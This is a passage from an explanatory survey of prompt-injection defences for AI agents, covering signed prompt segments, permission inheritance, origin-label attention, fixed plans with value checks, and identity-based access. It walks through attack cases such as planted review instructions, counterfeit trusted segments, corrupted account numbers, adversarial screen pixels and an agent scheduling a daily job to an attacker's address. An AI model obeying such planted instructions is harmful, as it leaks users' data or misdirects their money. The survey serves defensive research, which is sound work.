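2. It adds a record to each segment with the type of content, the source, the time and a trust rating.
3. It signs the segment and its record together with a private key.
4. A gateway, which is an ordinary program in front of the model, checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if any of them is invalid.
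5. The model receives the labelled segments, with a warning never to follow instructions in an untrusted one.

Code carries out the first four steps, but only the fifth deals with the risotto review. The application correctly signed that review as untrusted content, so the gateway lets it through. Whether the planted line works then depends on whether the model treats the review as untrusted.

Peh tried 300 injections of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an ordinary prompt, 260 succeeded, and with the signed and labelled prompt, none did. The signing and checking took about 2 milliseconds per request. However, the ordinary prompt had neither labels nor a warning, so the improvement may have come entirely from telling the model which text to distrust. The attacks were also simple, and Peh had not adapted them to the defence.

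Peh tested the signatures themselves only once. In that test, a review contained a fake end marker followed by a counterfeit "trusted" segment, and the gateway rejected the prompt because the counterfeit had no valid signature. An application that assembles the whole prompt itself could also prevent this by neutralising any markers in the review, as websites do with code in user comments. Signatures are more useful when segments pass through several systems before reaching the model.

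*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) specifies a similar combination of integrity codes and boundary tags. Its contributors come from companies including Amazon, Google and Cisco, but they report no measurements. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer, already uses labels of this kind. It wraps outside content in unique markers and adds a security notice. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, examined its code and found that only the model receives these markers and that no later check uses them before the agent acts.

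In 2025, adaptive attacks defeated most published prompt defences. Maloyan and Namiot conclude from such results that attackers can bypass any safety signal that exists only in the model's context.

### Checking actions in ordinary code

A check on what the agent does can hold even after an injection has fooled the model. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose one for agents that break a request into smaller ones. A user might ask for an analysis of quarterly sales, and the agent might then write itself a further prompt to search the fourth-quarter report for revenue. Each prompt becomes a record,

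P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ),

where the policy lists what the prompt may and may not touch, and σ is the agent's signature on the other fields. Derived prompts also carry a copy of the user's original request. When the agent calls a tool, a program in front of the tool checks the signature and applies the policy.

A derived prompt inherits its limits as follows:

allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

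denied(child) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

Suppose the user's request allows the sales folder and the calendar, and denies password files. The file-reading tool allows the sales and personnel folders, and the organisation allows the calendar and both folders. The derived prompt may then read only the sales folder, which all three allow. Because each new prompt gets only the intersection of these permissions, its permissions cannot grow from one step to the next, and anything the original request denied stays denied.

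If the sales report contains a planted instruction to look for passwords, the model may write a prompt that does so. That prompt will still be signed with the agent's key, since the signature only proves which agent wrote it. The inherited policy stops this attack, but it would not stop a planted instruction to leave the worst month out of the analysis, because that needs no new permission. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their scheme cannot prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions and that it depends on someone writing complete policies.

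Their proofs of the inheritance rules are short and convincing, because the rules follow directly from the set operations. The experimental evidence is much weaker. They report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but give no sample sizes, and Rajagopalan works for the company whose platform they used.

### Origin labels inside the model

A developer could also build the label into the network, in a form that text cannot imitate. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, modified several existing models in this way. The application gives every token one of four labels:

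- 0 for the developer's instructions
- 1 for the model's own earlier output
- 2 for the user's words and other permitted content
- 3 for untrusted content from outside

An attacker who writes an email chooses its words but not its label.

The network converts each label into a list of numbers and adds it to the numbers that represent the token. It also uses the labels to adjust attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. Normally, how much token i draws from token j depends on a score computed from their content. The modified score is

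aᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers computed from the two tokens, and rᵢ and rⱼ are their labels. The adjustment B starts at zero for most pairs of labels. It starts at a large negative number, −δ, where the model's output or the user's words would draw on untrusted text.

A token's share of attention is proportional to e raised to its score. If there are only two tokens and their scores are equal, each gets half. If one of them is untrusted, subtracting a δ of 5 from its score reduces its share to e⁻⁵/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.7%.

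Zhang, Huang and Gu then trained the models to ignore planted instructions, and gave other copies the same kind of training without the origin labels. The table shows how often injections succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Test set | Original model | Trained without origin labels | Trained with origin labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP (similar to the training data) | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
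| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |

The labels helped most against unfamiliar kinds of attack, although the largest gain was on a set of only 178 examples. Two adaptive attacks that used the model's weights succeeded about half the time on the original model and less than 2% of the time on the modified one. On ordinary requests, a judge model preferred the modified Llama's answers to the original's 49% of the time, so the two were about equally good. For a modified Mistral, the figure was 43%.

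When Zhang, Huang and Gu switched off the attention adjustment, injections succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original model. The defence therefore depends almost entirely on the model giving very little attention to untrusted text. This is a serious drawback for an agent that must read such text because, as they acknowledge, the model suppresses useful outside content as strongly as a planted instruction.

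In both their training data and the SEP test, they labelled only the planted words as untrusted and the rest of the document as permitted, which avoided this difficulty. A real application cannot identify which sentence an attacker planted, and if it could, it could delete that sentence. The application would have to label the whole email as untrusted, and the model might then be unable to summarise it.

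### Letting text in without letting it choose actions

Another approach is to let a model read the stranger's text in full but give that model no power to act. Simon Willison proposed using two models for this in 2023, and Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it works. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a supplier called Acme, the steps might be:

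1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the two values.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and records where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the program checks a policy, such as a rule that the account number must come from a trusted source.

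Text in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. But an attacker who can change the account number does not need to give any instruction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection as successful if the agent takes an action outside the plan or the attacker corrupts a value that the plan uses. A fixed plan prevents unplanned actions, but only the policy in step 4 protects the values.

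FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), plans one action at a time and tracks the least trusted material that has influenced the planner so far. Under one of its policies, the code allows an action only if everything that has influenced the planner is trusted.

These checks block a lot of legitimate work. Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, fixes the whole plan in advance and can add checks on where values came from. They tested it with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. They also split each task into several requests, so the agent had to reuse earlier results.

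| Test | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Fixed plan | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | Fixed plan and value checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Fixed plan | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | Fixed plan and value checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On single requests, the value checks stopped the only four attacks, out of 949, that had still succeeded without them. They also prevented nearly half of the tasks that had been completed without them, because ordinary tasks, such as paying an invoice, often require an agent to act on information from outside. On these figures alone, the checks are hardly worth using, but the test probably understates their benefit because its attacks plant instructions, which a fixed plan already blocks, rather than false account numbers.

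Girrens and Wang suggest that finer rules could recover some of the lost tasks, for example by setting a separate trust requirement for each value an action uses. CaMeL and FIDES also combine a protected planner with value checks. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), their designers report strong results on AgentDojo.

A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because what will appear there is not known in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for every situation it could predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance that the leading models achieved without this protection.

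An attacker could still influence which branch of the plan the agent took. An advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click it, because the plan included closing such notices. Foerster and colleagues also created an adversarial example in the narrow sense by altering the pixels of an advertisement so that the model reading the screen reported the wrong place to click. Value checks are little help here because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. Fixed plans also fail when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, because the planner cannot read those instructions in advance.

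Sometimes the attacker only wants to influence the agent's opinion. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the planted recommendation to the user. No rule forbade this, because the user was allowed to see the reviews.

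*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines what protection would mean in such cases. If J(q, d) is the agent's judgement on request q after reading document d, then

J(q, d′) = J(q, d)

should hold whenever d′ differs from d only in ways that are irrelevant to the task. A restaurant's rating, for example, should not change when someone adds a fake system message to a review. This closely resembles the definition of a robust classifier. Controlling the agent's actions does not provide it, so the model itself has to be robust.

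### Taking away one ability

A simpler policy is to limit what any one agent can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities in a session. The choices for an email agent are as follows.

| Ability given up | How the email agent would work |
|---|---|
| Reading untrusted input | It reads messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
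| Access to private data or sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment with no real data |
| Changing things or communicating with outsiders | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft |

Only the first option restricts the admissible set. Meta also suggests it for an internal coding agent, which would filter everything it reads by author so that it could change company systems without constant approval. Filtering by author is much more practical for an engineering team than for an ordinary inbox, because colleagues write most of what the coding agent needs.

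Meta says the rule limits the worst consequences of an injection but does not prevent an agent from giving false information in its answer. Human approval can also fail if people confirm requests without reading them.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, mainly removes the third ability. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to other services, including Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads. When the model browses, it reads stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

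This setting reduces the ways a successful injection could send private data to an attacker. Its restrictions are in ordinary code, so they still apply after an injection succeeds. It is not a strict admission rule, because a stored page can still contain a planted instruction. Users lose many of the features that make an agent useful, and OpenAI recommends the setting only for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams.

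### Checking the person

A provider can also check who is asking. A vaccine researcher and someone with harmful aims could both ask which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. A filter that examines only the text has to allow both requests or block both. Adding that they work in a laboratory wouldn't distinguish the researcher, because anyone can write that.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes tying access to verified identity. A classifier would sort the model's answers into risk categories. Everyday answers would need no check, while answers involving advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would require confirmation from the user's institution. A third party would verify the user's work email address and ask an authorised representative to confirm the user's position. The provider would still refuse clearly harmful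 requests from anyone.

This would also hinder people who split a harmful request into many innocent-looking questions, because every question in a restricted category would need the same credentials. But it would also block independent researchers, students and people at institutions that the verifier doesn't recognise, who might have good reasons to ask those questions. Wybitul concedes that the scheme would create unequal access, raise privacy concerns and inconvenience users when the classifier makes mistakes.

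The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. It also needs a reliable classifier, and a small external one may miss things that the main model can express. To address this, Wybitul suggests training a small module inside the model to hold the specialist knowledge, so that using the module triggers the identity check. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large language model.

Anyone who steals a verified researcher's account also gets that researcher's access. A dishonest researcher already has it, as the authenticated attackers in the earlier examples did. Stronger login checks and records of restricted answers can reduce the damage, but they do not reveal what the person intends to do with an answer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised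 to take there.

Identity checks also do nothing about prompt injection, because a verified user's agent can still read a hostile web page.

### A colleague's email that quotes a web page

Suppose Ana sends a colleague a signed email recommending a hotel for a work trip, and pastes in text from a web page about it. Neither of them has noticed that the text includes an instruction for AI agents to send the reader's itinerary to an outside address. The colleague asks an agent to book the hotel Ana recommends. The defences would handle this email in different ways.

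| Defence | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Signature check or list of trusted senders | The email passes, because Ana really sent it |
| Origin labels in the model, with the email marked as permitted | The planted line gets the same treatment as Ana's own words |
| Origin labels in the model, with the email marked as untrusted | The model pays little attention to the planted line or to Ana's suggestion |
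| Fixed plan | The agent cannot send the itinerary, but the page may influence which hotel it books |
| Fixed plan and value checks | The agent books nothing unless a policy lets it take a hotel's name from an email |

Ana, like the accountant who attached a supplier's invoice, signed words she had not written. Her mail program could mark quoted passages, but it would miss anything she pasted in as ordinary text. It is safest to assume that any free-form email may contain a stranger's words, whoever signed it.

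The same caution has to apply to anything the agent makes from the email. Girrens and Wang treat a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted too, so that a model cannot turn an attacker's text into trusted text by rewriting it. Maloyan and Namiot propose keeping a full list of sources. If an agent produces an item from inputs b₁ to bₙ, then

sources(new item) = sources(b₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(bₙ),

so the list can grow but never shrink.

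In one example, an email recommends a daily "health check" for the computer of an agent's owner and includes an attacker's web address. The agent saves a note about it. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker's address every day. A check on who gave the order would not stop this, because the request came from the owner. Under the proposed design, the code would find the email among the job's sources and block the job until the owner approved that exact job, including its destination. The design's effectiveness against attacks has not yet been measured.

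Models can also recognise some of these attacks without help. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to refund a friend who had overpaid for dinner. The subject line of the friend's payment contained a message, written as if from the user, asking the agent to send money to another account first. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored it in all four runs. This is encouraging, but four runs with one crude message are weak evidence that the model would resist a more careful attacker.

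A signature can safely authorise more when the message can't contain anyone else's words. For example, Ana could send a signed form that names one hotel from a list her company has approved. Even if the web page had misled her, the worst result would be a booking at a different approved hotel. Similarly, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*, FIDES can let an untrusted source supply a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list, because such a value gives an attacker little influence. The amount of influence still depends on the question, since a single yes can be enough to approve a loan.
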